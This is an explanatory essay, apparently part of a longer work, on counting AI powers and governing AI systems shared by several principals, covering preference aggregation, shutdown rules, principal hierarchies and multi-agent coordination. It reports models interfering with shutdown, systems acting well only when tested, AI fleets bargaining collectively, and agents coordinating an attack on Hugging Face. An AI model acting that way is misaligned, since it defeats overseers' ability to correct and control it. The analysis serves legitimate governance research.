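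This affects the thousand firms that share a vendor. If each uses its copy to screen job applicants, someone the model wrongly rejects may be rejected by all of them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising this argument in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because the failures coincide. For the same reason, Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns organisations not to put much trust in agreement between AI agents that check one another's work.

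A thousand firms can therefore be free to make their own decisions and still make the same mistake on the same day. But they would not be a single power, because nobody could use the shared fault to give them all orders unless the vendor or an attacker learned how to exploit it.

### Counting by goals

Operational separation is a poor guide to the number of powers, because a thousand copies with a shared goal and a thousand AI systems with rival goals both count as a thousand. To count powers, we need a test based on what the systems are trying to achieve.

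Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a way of counting AIs for legal purposes. They imagine an AI assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself to speed up a customer's home internet. The copies work with models from other companies, and the group breaks into a defence contractor's network. The question is whether the assistant and its copies count as one culprit or eighteen.

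Arbel and colleagues say that the law needs two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an AI's action to the human behind it. "Thick" identification sorts AIs into agents, each with a stable and coherent set of goals, so that a penalty falls on whichever agent caused the harm.

They explain thick identification with two identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna will never deter her, so the law has to treat the twins as two agents. But suppose both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's crimes and take the punishment while Betty carries on. To deter them, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

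By this test, the thousand copies that share a goal are one agent, though they are operationally separate systems. If one copy shut down, the others would continue the same plan, and they would have no reason to fight over which one finished it.

Two copies can seem to share a goal when they don't. Arbel and colleagues point out that some goals are *indexical*, meaning they refer to the agent who has them. If you want to climb Kilimanjaro, you won't be satisfied when your friend climbs it. Suppose a thousand copies each want to control the world's electricity supply personally. Their goals are the same word for word, but only one copy can succeed, so copies with identical weights and instructions can be a thousand rival powers rather than one.

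There is a little evidence about how current models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which some models interfered with attempts to shut them down, and did so more often when researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies, but the models may have been reacting to a more dramatic prompt. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test. Researchers tell a model that they will shut it down and give its work either to an identical deployment or to an unrelated model that is equally good at the job. A model that minded only the unrelated replacement would seem to regard the identical one as itself.

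Applying the goal test to real systems would be difficult. Arbel and colleagues list several obstacles: swarms of copies, teams made up of different companies' models, agents whose parts change one by one, agents that exist only for minutes, and copies that inherit only some of the original's memories. Above all, we can't read an AI system's goals directly and have to infer them from its behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that the AI agents in a 2026 cyberattack began to call themselves a "swarm", but the name doesn't show that they had a common goal.

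Arbel and colleagues would avoid much of this investigation by creating a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AI systems. The company would hold the money and computing power the AI systems needed. Those systems would have a strong reason to share control only with others that had the same goals, and badly organised companies would go bankrupt. In time, each surviving company would behave like one agent, and courts could count companies instead of minds. This might work for AI systems that depend on legal property, but not for the escaped AIs in the table, because no court could fine them.

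### When a board stops acting as one

An institution counts as one stakeholder only while it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Suppose nine directors run a laboratory that has one powerful AI system. The laboratory is one controller as long as the directors agree.

Suppose the people who run a laboratory vote five to four to sell access to its AI system. The four who lost strongly disagree, but they accept the result, so the system receives one set of instructions. The laboratory is still one controller, because an institution can have internal disagreements and still count as one if it has a way to settle them.

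Now suppose the four say the vote was invalid, and the head of engineering, who has the passwords, sides with them. Both groups give the system orders, and both can interfere with it if it disobeys. There are now two controllers, so the arrangement has gone from single/single to multi/single, although nobody has joined or left the laboratory or built another AI system.

Critch and Krueger expect something like this to happen to the creators of powerful AI. The creators may not have discussed what they would do with the system, perhaps because they weren't confident it would work. Once it works, much more depends on that decision, and people who used to act as one may find that they want different things.

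The same could happen to the world assembly. It is one controller and one top-level power as long as its members obey its votes. If they split into two camps that can each resist the other, there are two controllers and two top-level powers, but still only one AI system. In the laboratory's case, the number of top-level powers probably wouldn't change, because a government could settle the dispute.

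Critch and Krueger count humans by unity of purpose and organisation, but AI systems by the flow of information. Under the AI rule, a company with a thousand employees would count as a thousand stakeholders, since far more information moves inside a person's head than between colleagues. A thousand copies of an AI with a shared goal might count as one system under the human rule. So when we call a company with a fleet of AI agents "single/multi", part of the difference between "single" and "multi" comes from using different rules for humans and AI systems.

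There are practical reasons for this choice. For a system that takes orders from a company, the main question is whether the orders are consistent, whereas an engineer who builds a fleet has to deal with the slow connections between its members. But the different rules make it risky to compare the two numbers, so a count of one controller and a thousand AI systems doesn't show that the humans are more united than the machines.

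### Who controls it, and who benefits

Suppose a laboratory builds an AI system to serve everyone on Earth, and only the laboratory can instruct it, correct it or switch it off. The system has one controller and more than eight billion principals. Since "stakeholder" covers both roles, the system is single/single if we count controllers and multi/single if we count the people it serves.

Aristotle drew the distinction between rulers and beneficiaries in the *Politics*, where he classified governments by how many people rule and whether they rule for the common good or for their own. Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, a workshop paper from February 2026, applies this scheme to three AI scenarios. Two are the singleton and multipolar scenarios from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The third is the ecosystem scenario, which comes from Japanese researchers and in which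 many kinds of AI systems, people and companies depend on one another.

| Scenario | Number of rulers | If they rule for the common good | If they rule for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One | Monarchy, or a philosopher king | Tyranny |
| Multipolar | A few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Ecosystem | Many | Polity (Aristotle's good form of rule by the many) | Mob rule |

Inoue considers the ecosystem the most promising of the three. Inoue thinks a good outcome is possible but very unlikely in the multipolar scenario, because the competitors would keep putting their own interests first. In an ecosystem, a general collapse would hurt every member, so each would have a reason to keep the others going. This argument depends on the members' need for one another rather than their number, so it would also apply to just two powers that couldn't survive without each other.

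Aristotle's second question usefully adds to the three counts, because none of them covers whom a power serves. But Inoue's answer to the first question, about the number of rulers, doesn't separate an AI system from the people who control it, a fault it shares with much of the earlier writing on singletons. Inoue defines a singleton as a single agent that is "either an AI system or the organization controlling it". The philosopher king could therefore be a wise machine that nobody can stop, or a group of executives with an obedient one. People living under the executives might vote them out, sue them or outlive them, but none of that would work on the machine.

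Inoue also makes whom the ruler serves depend on whether alignment succeeds. In the singleton scenario, success leads to a monarchy that considers the welfare of all humanity, and failure leads to tyranny. But an AI system could be perfectly aligned with a selfish dictator. Alignment would then have succeeded, at least from the dictator's point of view, and the result would still be tyranny.

If we distinguish rulers from beneficiaries, the laboratory that serves everyone is a monarchy in Aristotle's terms. Its billions of principals may live very well, and the laboratory may have written careful rules about whose wishes come first. But the principals don't rule, and they can't undo any changes the laboratory makes to those rules. If the system later escapes and continues to serve everyone, it will itself become the monarch, with the same number of principals and no controller.

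## What changes when one AI serves many principals?

An AI system with a single principal could, in theory, do exactly what that person wants. But when two principals disagree, nothing the system does can fully satisfy both, however well it is built. A laboratory that wants its system to serve everyone on Earth will face this problem, because people want different things.

Researchers often study the one-person case with an *assistance game*, a mathematical model in which a robot tries to maximise a person's payoff but doesn't know at first what the person values. The person and the robot have the same goal, so the person benefits from teaching the robot honestly. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people with one robot. The robot maximises some combination of everybody's payoffs, but each person cares only about their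 own, so some may do better by misleading the robot.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that a system can perform almost perfectly and be quite open about how it works while serving one group of principals at the expense of another. An engineer who tested it only with the favoured group would miss the harm to the other group.

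### Adding up what people want

The obvious way to serve two people is to add up their interests. Let *U*₁ and *U*₂ be their *utilities*, numbers that represent how much each of them values an outcome. The AI system then picks whatever gives the highest expected value of

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂,

where the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1 and determine how much each person counts.

Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. The robot chooses the division with the highest weighted average of their values. With equal weights, it splits the cake evenly, because an even split scores 20 and giving the whole cake to either person scores 15. It gives Alice the whole cake only if her weight is above two thirds.

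A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this method. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would make one principal better off without making another worse off. If the principals agree on how likely each outcome is, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

We can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. The robot can also choose between policies at random, which fills in the space between the points and makes a solid shape with no dents. The Pareto-optimal policies lie along the shape's upper right edge. Each point on that edge is the shape's farthest point in some direction, and that direction gives the weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities.

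The theorem doesn't determine which weights to use. A robot that ignores Bob is Pareto-optimal too, since any change that helped him would make Alice worse off. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, remarks that two nations would be unlikely to agree to such a deal. Each side will also refuse any weights that leave it worse off than its best alternative to an agreement, such as building its own system.

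Fickinger and colleagues mention an egalitarian rule, which maximises the utility of whoever does worst instead of the sum of everyone's utilities. If one plan gives two people utilities of 10 and 1, and another gives them 5 each, adding favours the first plan, but the egalitarian rule favours the second.

### When principals expect different things

Harsanyi's result depends on the principals having the same beliefs. Critch showed that principals with different beliefs can both prefer a deal that favours whoever turns out to be right. Suppose a whole cake is worth 30 to Alice or Bob, and half is worth 20. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake, Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one, and neither cares about the colour. If they agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to an even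 split.

No fixed weights can produce this policy. If Alice's weight is below one third, the robot always gives Bob the cake. If it is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake, and if it is above two thirds, the robot always gives it to Alice. At the exact thresholds, the robot is indifferent between two of these options, but even then one principal expects less than 27.

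The agreement is a bet, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares the robot to someone who holds the money while two friends bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer wouldn't normally affect anything the friends do, but here it determines who gets the money.

Critch proved that every Pareto-optimal policy has to settle such bets. When the robot judges how good an action would be for Alice, it has to use Alice's beliefs, and for Bob it has to use Bob's. It also has to change how much each of them counts as it observes the world:

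new weight ∝ old weight × the probability that the principal gave to what the robot observed.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and the cake looks red. Alice had given this a probability of 0.9 and Bob had given it 0.1. Multiplying each person's weight by their probability gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob, so the weights are now 9 to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it all to Bob. A second prediction that favored Alice by the same 9 to 1 ratio would make the weights 81 to 1, while one that favored Bob by that ratio would make them equal again.

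If Alice and Bob agree on how likely the robot is to see each thing it might see, both weights get multiplied by the same number and their ratio never changes. Harsanyi's rule, which uses fixed weights, is therefore the special case in which the principals have no differing predictions to bet on.

The calculation looks like Bayes' rule, which people use to update beliefs from new evidence, but here the evidence changes how much each person's wishes count. The robot gives more influence to people whose predictions are accurate. Critch admits this is counterintuitive. He also suggests that a person torn between two moral outlooks who followed the same rule might feel as though they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

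Alice and Bob both agree to this beforehand because each expects to win. Once the robot has seen a red cake, Bob gets nothing, though he would have had half if he had insisted on a split. The bet was a good one given his beliefs when he made it, but that doesn't give him a reason to be happy with it now.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, observed this in a small simulation. An agent moved across a grid representing a frozen lake. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always worked, while the other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed it would slip on one move in five.

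In the first run no moves slipped. The agent set off towards goal 2, but after eight successful moves it turned around and headed for goal 1. Each success had multiplied the odds in favour of the first principal by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so eight of them multiplied the odds by about six. The second run showed that a principal who is certain of something can lose all influence over the system after one surprise. The first move slipped, which the first principal had considered impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero. It could never recover, because each update multiplies the existing weight.

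Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal still expected at each step. In the first run, this stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. They note that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. This would undermine the bet, which is worth making only if the loser can't back out. If Bob can stop the robot and demand half once it has seen a red cake, Alice has little reason to offer him the whole cake when it is green.

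Sharing an AI system would be much harder for two governments than for Alice and Bob. Suppose one government predicts that a trade deal will calm a hostile neighbour, and the other predicts that it will lead to war. As one prediction proved right, the system would gradually give more weight to that government's wishes on everything, including matters unrelated to trade or the neighbour. The other government might then withdraw when doing so would cause the most harm.

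The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice learns that Bob has already seen the bakery's order book, she should probably change her mind about the colour rather than bet against him. Critch suggests that people might trade information for influence, so that Alice gives up some of her weight in exchange for what Bob knows. He lists this as an open problem, along with how to get people to report their beliefs and wishes honestly.

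### When people misstate what they want

Suppose two people share an AI system that sets a policy on a scale from 0 to 10. One wants a 4 and the other wants a 10. The system asks each of them what number they want and takes the average, which is 7. If the first person claims to want a 0, the average becomes 5, which is closer to the 4 they actually want. The second person can't respond by exaggerating, because 10 is already the top of the scale.

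On a scale with no limits, the first person could do even better by claiming −2, which makes the average exactly 4. With *N* people, the perfect lie is *N* times your own ideal minus the sum of everyone else's claims. The second person could use the same formula, and the two would then go on exaggerating forever.

Fickinger and colleagues show that people can use similar tricks on systems that learn by watching them. In their model, each person demonstrates a task, and the robot works out what they all value and acts on the sum of their values. They want a *straightforward* mechanism, in which everyone has a strategy that is best no matter what anyone else does. Using a 1973 theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, they prove that this is nearly impossible when the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does afterwards. In that case, a straightforward mechanism without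 randomness must either let one person decide or restrict the robot to two possible outcomes. One with randomness must be a mixture of mechanisms that each either allow only two outcomes or let one person choose among lotteries.

The researchers also tested a common learning method on a grid of thirty squares, where each person's reward depended on three features of the squares. The second person cared about the first two features. When the first person cared only about the first feature, the second person did best by being honest. When the first person cared only about the third, the best demonstration the researchers could find for the second person was misleading. People who want similar things may therefore have no reason to lie.

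Working out how to manipulate the AI isn't hard, either. A follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), gives a fast procedure for finding the most useful misleading demonstration. The procedure is essentially the formula above, with features of behaviour instead of numbers on a scale.

They connect the problem to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and within a day a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. The pranksters sent a great many extreme messages, much as people might exaggerate their preferences to pull a compromise towards what they want. Microsoft, which wanted Tay to sound like a normal person, was also in conflict with users who mostly wanted to be entertained.

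People have less reason to lie about their preferences when they experience the results of their own demonstrations. Suppose a household's cooking robot learns by watching each person cook their own dinner for a month. Anyone who pretends to love very hot chillies will have to eat them for that month. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if people care enough about their own demonstrations, honesty is always the best strategy, even when no single person dictates the outcome and the robot has more than two options. In a vote with three people and three options, the share of possible preferences open to manipulation falls from a third to a ninth when the demonstrations are given as much weight as the result.

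This remedy works best when the robot's later actions don't matter too much compared with the demonstration. In the December paper, where payoffs are whole numbers up to some maximum *M*, the proof requires people to care more than *M* times as much about the demonstration as about what the robot does next. If payoffs can be as high as 10, the month of cooking has to matter more than ten times as much as all the robot's later dinners. When an AI system will run an economy for decades, its later actions matter far more than the demonstration, so a government could easily put up with an unpleasant month of demonstrations in exchange for decades of influence.

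Another solution is to use the median, the middle value when you put the answers in order. Suppose three people want 4, 6 and 10. The median is 6. If the first person claims 0 instead of 4, the median is still 6. If they claim 8, it rises to 8, which is worse for them. The second person already gets what they want, and the third can't raise the median by claiming more than 10, so nobody can gain by lying.

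The median can avoid the problem Gibbard's theorem describes because the theorem assumes that people might have any preferences. The median is safe from manipulation if everybody has one favourite point on the line and likes options less the farther they are from it. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. People may have single-peaked preferences about the temperature of an office, but this is less realistic for a war, where someone might think a half-hearted effort is worse than either fighting with full force or staying out. Fickinger and colleagues think that the preferences behind real tasks often have several peaks, so they don't assume single-peaked preferences.

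With only two people, the usual median is the same as the average, so people can again gain by lying. Always taking the lower number would remove that incentive, but with ideals of 4 and 10 the result would be 4, which is 6 below what the second person wanted. The median also ignores how strongly people feel.

Companies already train language models on many people's preferences. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people called labelers compare pairs of answers, and the company trains the model to give the kind they prefer. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if labelers lie to make the model suit themselves. They found that one dishonest labeler could make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. The labeler exaggerates about a feature that no labeler really cares about, and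 so gains a lot of influence over the other features.

They also proved that with *k* labelers, any method that never rewards lying will in the worst case give the group at most 1/*k* of the benefit it could have had. This is because, as Gibbard showed, such a method must either follow one labeler or choose between two fixed options, and either approach can be terrible for almost everyone.

Their own method estimates how much each labeler values each feature of an answer, allows for errors in the estimates, and takes the median across labelers for each feature. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across the plausible medians. Labelers can still gain a little by lying, but the gain shrinks as they provide more data. With many labelers and a lot of data, the result approaches the best one for the group. The proof assumes that the model can adjust every feature independently,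 so the guarantee no longer applies if, for example, more detailed answers always take longer to read.

The results also assume that the labelers are representative of the people the model will serve. In practice a company often hires them, and they may care more about getting paid than about how the model behaves. Governments on a committee would have much stronger reasons than these labelers to misstate their wishes.

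### Running a shared system

Critch and Krueger assume that a powerful AI system with several stakeholders would probably have a committee in charge of it, and their five research directions for multi/single are mostly about helping that committee. One is to keep the committee's discussions private from the system. Suppose a member suspects that the system is misaligned and wants to propose a shutdown. The member may prefer to say nothing, because if the others vote no and the system finds out, the system could make a later shutdown harder.

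Locked rooms and secure computers are the obvious way to keep the committee's private discussions from leaking. Critch and Krueger would also like systems to ignore those discussions even if they do leak. They suggest borrowing mathematical methods from fairness research that stop a program's decisions from depending on certain information about people. The drawback is that the committee might not notice a leak, because the system would behave as if nothing had leaked.

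Their next proposal has the opposite aim. A committee's instructions will always leave gaps, and to fill them the system may need to predict what the members would decide if they met for much longer. It would have to know how they argue, who has authority over whom, and perhaps what would happen if one of them threatened to leave and build a rival system. But a system that can predict a committee's discussions could also manipulate them. Critch and Krueger describe the two aims as directly contrary and call serving both an interesting and potentially important problem.

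An AI system might also help the members settle factual disagreements. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two ideally rational people start with the same assumptions, and each knows the other's conclusion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their conclusions must be the same. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later described a procedure that brings two such people to within a margin *ε* of each other after they exchange about 1/*ε*² bits of messages. For a margin of 0.1, that is about 100 bits, or roughly a dozen letters of text. But real committee members are unlikely to start with the same assumptions, and a system that pushed them too hard to agree could lead them into a shared delusion.

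Principals who still disagree may be able to agree on a plan anyway. The shifting weights in negotiable reinforcement learning are meant for this situation. Critch and Krueger also want people to be able to reveal their disagreements without regretting it, just as bidders in certain auctions never regret bidding what an item is worth to them. They worry that people who can always find an acceptable plan will stop caring about who is right. A system that gave more influence to better forecasters might reduce this danger, since people with careless beliefs would lose influence.

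The last of the five directions, *shareable execution control*, would give each stakeholder control over part of how the system runs. The simplest version is a computer that starts only after several people enter their passwords. A more elaborate one is secure multi-party computation, a form of cryptography in which several parties run a calculation together without showing each other their data. Stakeholders who don't trust cryptography could divide the trained system into physical parts and keep one each, so that it works only when they combine them.

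Two institutions could also exchange control without merging. A laboratory might let a rival restrict how it uses a new technology, in return for the same right over the rival. Each would then have some protection against the risks the other is most willing to take.

### Who may stop it?

Critch and Krueger give two possible rules for shutting down a shared system. One requires all the stakeholders to agree, while the other lets any one of them shut it down. They suggest that different systems may need different rules.

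For a rough calculation, suppose that five stakeholders judge independently whether there is a danger, and that each has an 80% chance of recognising a real one and a 1% chance of seeing one that isn't there.

| Who must agree to a shutdown | Chance of stopping a dangerous system | Chance of stopping a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | More than 99.9% | 4.9% |
| At least three | 94% | 0.001% |
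| All five | 33% | Practically zero |

Much of the majority rule's advantage here comes from assuming that the governments make errors independently. Five governments that rely on the same test results could all miss the same danger. A 4.9% chance of a needless shutdown is acceptable if the shutdown would only delay some research, but far too high if the system runs hospitals and power stations. Critch and Krueger regard this as a general argument against building AI systems whose sudden shutdown would do widespread harm.

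Stakeholders may also use a shutdown for reasons other than safety. If any of the five can stop a system that everyone depends on, each can threaten to do so to get what it wants, and the weights in the original agreement will have little effect. Bob could use such a threat to get out of his bet. Critch and Krueger would therefore give this power only to trustworthy institutions and let others revoke it if they suspect abuse. But whoever can revoke it could also do so just before a justified shutdown.

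Shared control has a safety advantage. Critch and Krueger suppose that two groups would each accept some danger to the public for their own goals, such as a political programme. If both have to approve what the system does, neither can risk everybody's lives for a cause that only it believes in. But they don't think more overseers are always better, because responsibility may be so spread out that everyone expects somebody else to act.

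Different rules for stopping and restarting may help. For example, any stakeholder could pause the system for a week, and a majority could then decide whether to resume. A false alarm would stop the system for at most a week, and no stakeholder could credibly threaten to stop it forever on their own. This would work only if a week's pause were harmless and stakeholders couldn't take turns pausing the system.

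The AI system also has to recognise whose order to stop is valid. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to its legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which obeys anybody. This distinction is easy to apply when a thief gives orders to a system with one owner, but much harder when a board splits and each half claims to be the legitimate one. More obedience training cannot help the system determine which half is right.

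### How AI companies rank principals

Most of today's AI systems have at least three principals: the company that makes the model, the business that builds a product with it, and the person who uses the product. Their interests can conflict, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes the choice of who takes precedence as partly a governance question that technical work can't settle by itself. AI companies have mostly made this choice by ranking the principals.

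OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. In the December 2025 version, a few root rules come first, and nobody outside OpenAI can override them. System-level rules come second, and OpenAI can vary them between products. The instructions of developers, OpenAI's name for the businesses that build on its models, come third, and users' instructions come fourth. Guidelines come last, and these are defaults that both developers and users can change. If a bank tells its chatbot to discuss only banking, the chatbot should turn down a customer who asks for a poem. It should also refuse if the bank tells it to break a root rule.

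Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It names Anthropic, operators (roughly what OpenAI calls developers) and users as Claude's principals. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but Anthropic says this isn't a strict hierarchy. Operators can limit what Claude does for users, but they can't turn Claude against users. For instance, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can seek help elsewhere. If the principals disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say.

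These rankings differ from Harsanyi's weighted sum, in which a user who cared a lot about something could outweigh a business that cared only slightly. In a ranking, the business normally wins however little it cares, except where the company has reserved some protection for the user. A ranking is easier to apply because nobody has to measure how much anyone cares. It also gives people less reason to exaggerate, since claiming to care more doesn't raise their rank.

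Ranking principals by role doesn't help much when two people have the same role. Under the Model Spec, a later instruction normally replaces an earlier one from the same level. If two colleagues shared an assistant and both counted as users, this rule would favour whoever wrote last. Anthropic's constitution allows an operator to give users authority over different matters, so one might decide on a project's design and another on its resources. But the operator then has to anticipate what people will disagree about.

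Models don't yet handle several users very well. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports tests of 26 language models in which several people with different roles and levels of authority instructed one agent. Even leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users wanted conflicting things. They also revealed more private information as conversations went on, and became inefficient when they had to collect information from several people in turn. One likely reason is that developers have mostly designed these systems to satisfy one dominant user.

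### An AI project with several governments

In all of these documents the company remains at the top, so businesses and users have fairly limited control as principals. Some researchers have proposed AI projects that several governments would control together. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis suggested a Multinational AGI Consortium, in which member states would jointly support a single, highly secure institution and share the benefits. The members would also prohibit advanced AI development everywhere else. Without that prohibition, a government that lost an important vote could build its own system.

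The research organisation Forethought proposed a more specific model in 2025 in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. Intelsat was an international organisation that began in 1964 and ran communications satellites. Its members voted in proportion to their investment, and the United States started with 61% of the votes. Important decisions needed the support of the United States and of other members with at least another 12.5%, so the United States could block any decision but couldn't make important ones alone.

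Intelsat's voting shares were similar to Harsanyi's weights, although they applied to votes rather than utilities. The shares could also change over time, because later agreements linked them to how much each member used the satellites. In Critch's theorem, a member would instead gain influence by making better predictions. Use is much easier to measure than the quality of predictions, and a government can increase its use without having to admit that it was wrong.

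An AI project would also have to decide where to put its computers. Even with only 10% of the votes, a country that had the only data centre could switch the system off and perhaps seize it. The members could reduce this danger by keeping parts of the trained system in different countries, as Critch and Krueger suggest. But if the system needed every part to run, any one of those countries could stop it.

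## What changes when one controller directs many AIs?

In the single/multi cell of the two-by-two table, one controller directs many AI systems. The controller doesn't have to agree with anyone else on what the systems should do, as several governments sharing one system would. But the systems may interfere with each other, or cooperate in ways the controller never intended.

One ruler with a million AI systems is a singleton scenario if we count rulers and a multipolar one if we count AI systems. Either way, we would still need to know whether the systems work well together, and what the ruler could do with them that nobody could do with human staff.

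Critch and Krueger warn of two opposite failures. The systems may coordinate so badly that they pollute or use far too much energy, even though they all serve the same person. Or they may coordinate unexpectedly well, enough to bargain as a group with states or powerful corporations. A controller who tests the systems one at a time could miss either danger.

### Two robots at one junction

AI systems with exactly the same goal can still fail to cooperate. Suppose a warehouse owner has two robots whose paths cross at a junction with room for only one. In each round, each robot has a 50% chance of having a parcel to deliver, regardless of whether the other has one. A robot can see its own parcel, but shelves hide the other robot. Each robot then goes or waits, and undelivered parcels don't carry over to the next round. The owner gains 10 from each delivery and loses 20 from each crash. Each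 robot's only goal is to maximise the owner's total.

A robot with the warehouse to itself should go whenever it has a parcel, which earns 5 per round on average. If both robots follow this rule, exactly one of them has a parcel in half the rounds, and it delivers safely. In a quarter of the rounds both have parcels, and they crash. The average is

0.5 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 0.

Two robots are worth nothing together, even though each does the job perfectly alone. With ten robots at the junction, at least two would set off in about 99% of rounds.

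If the two robots can't communicate, their best strategy is for one of them always to wait. The other then earns 5 per round, and the owner has wasted the price of a robot. If each robot could see both parcels, they could make a delivery whenever there was at least one to make, which happens in three quarters of rounds, and earn 7.5 per round. They lose the extra 2.5 because each robot sees only one of the parcels, not because of bad motives or poor engineering.

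Computer scientists call this kind of problem a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein and colleagues introduced the framework in 2002, and Critch and Krueger recommend it for studying AI systems that work towards a common purpose. A Dec-POMDP has the following parts.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| *I* = {1, …, *n*} | The agents | Two robots |
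| *S* | The possible states of the world | Both have parcels, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does |
| *b*₀ | The probability of each starting state | One quarter each |
| *A*ᵢ | The actions that agent *i* can take | Go or wait |
| *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) | The probability of moving from state *s* to state *s*′ when the agents take the combined action *a* = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) | One quarter for every new state, whatever the robots do |
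| *R*(*s*, *a*) | The reward, a single number for the whole team | 10 for a delivery, −20 for a crash, otherwise 0 |
| Ωᵢ | The things that agent *i* might observe | "Parcel" or "no parcel" |
| *O*(*a*, *s*′, *o*) | The probability of the combined observation *o* = (*o*₁, …, *o*ₙ) when action *a* has led to state *s*′ | Each robot always sees its own parcel correctly |
| *h* | The number of rounds | As many as the owner likes |

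Each agent has a policy, *π*ᵢ, which gives an action for every sequence of observations that the agent might have made so far. The problem is to choose all the policies together so as to maximise the team's expected total reward,

E[*R*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *R*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … + *R*(*s*ₕ, *a*ₕ)],

where *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ are the state and the combined action in round *t*.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and the agents' actions. "Partially observable" means the agents may not see the whole state. "Decentralised" means each agent has to act on its own observations. If all the agents could instantly share all their observations, we could treat the fleet as a single agent.

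These problems grow quickly with the number of rounds. For one round, each robot's plan has to cover two possible observations, so there are 4 plans per robot and 16 pairs of plans. Two rounds give 4,096 pairs, and three give about 268 million. The warehouse owner can ignore this growth because each round is independent of the last, but if undelivered parcels piled up, the robots would have to plan ahead.

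### Messages, norms and coordinators

The robots could recover the missing 2.5 with one short message per round. The first robot would tell the second whether it had a parcel, and the second would go only if the first had none. The rule that one robot always waits is a cruder solution, but it needs no messages. Critch and Krueger want a theory of cooperating systems that includes both kinds of solution. They call rules like the one about waiting "norms", meaning constraints on individual members that keep the whole group working.

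They don't think anyone has such a theory yet. Some researchers train all the agents together and then let them act separately, while others let each agent learn for itself. No single method works well everywhere. More communication isn't always better. In a 2016 experiment that Critch and Krueger describe, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained a group of agents as one large neural network with limited channels between the agents. On four tasks, the group did better than both a version with no communication and a fully connected one.

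Instructing a fleet is therefore a different job from instructing each member well. Critch and Krueger suggest adding a coordinator, a unit that can only exchange messages with the others. In the warehouse, this would be a computer with no wheels that decides which robots may cross. Coordinators become more useful as fleets grow. If each of 30,000 agents had to deal directly with every other, there would be about 450 million pairs to manage. One coordinator would reduce that to 30,000 connections.

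Copies of the same AI system may also cause harm by all making the same choice. Suppose each of 30,000 copies considers using a little more electricity and correctly concludes that its own extra use would make no difference. If they all go ahead, they may overload the grid. Critch and Krueger compare this to a voter who considers staying home because his candidate will surely win, then realises that the candidate's other supporters may be thinking the same. An AI system that knew it had many copies could consider what would happen if they all made the same choice. However, a system that considers which copy it is may also consider whether it is in a safety test, and behave well only when it thinks it is being tested.

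### When the agents cooperate too well

A company can easily replace one AI system that stops doing its job. But if the systems that run every port in a country stopped together, they could demand a great deal before starting again, even if none of them was especially powerful. Critch and Krueger worry about this sort of collective bargaining. They also worry about unexpected coalitions. Developers who haven't foreseen a coalition probably haven't prepared a way to break it up.

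In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test and meant each of them to work alone. Investigators from METR, an institute that evaluates AI models, and from the safety organisation Redwood Research found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted METR's figure for the number of attackers.

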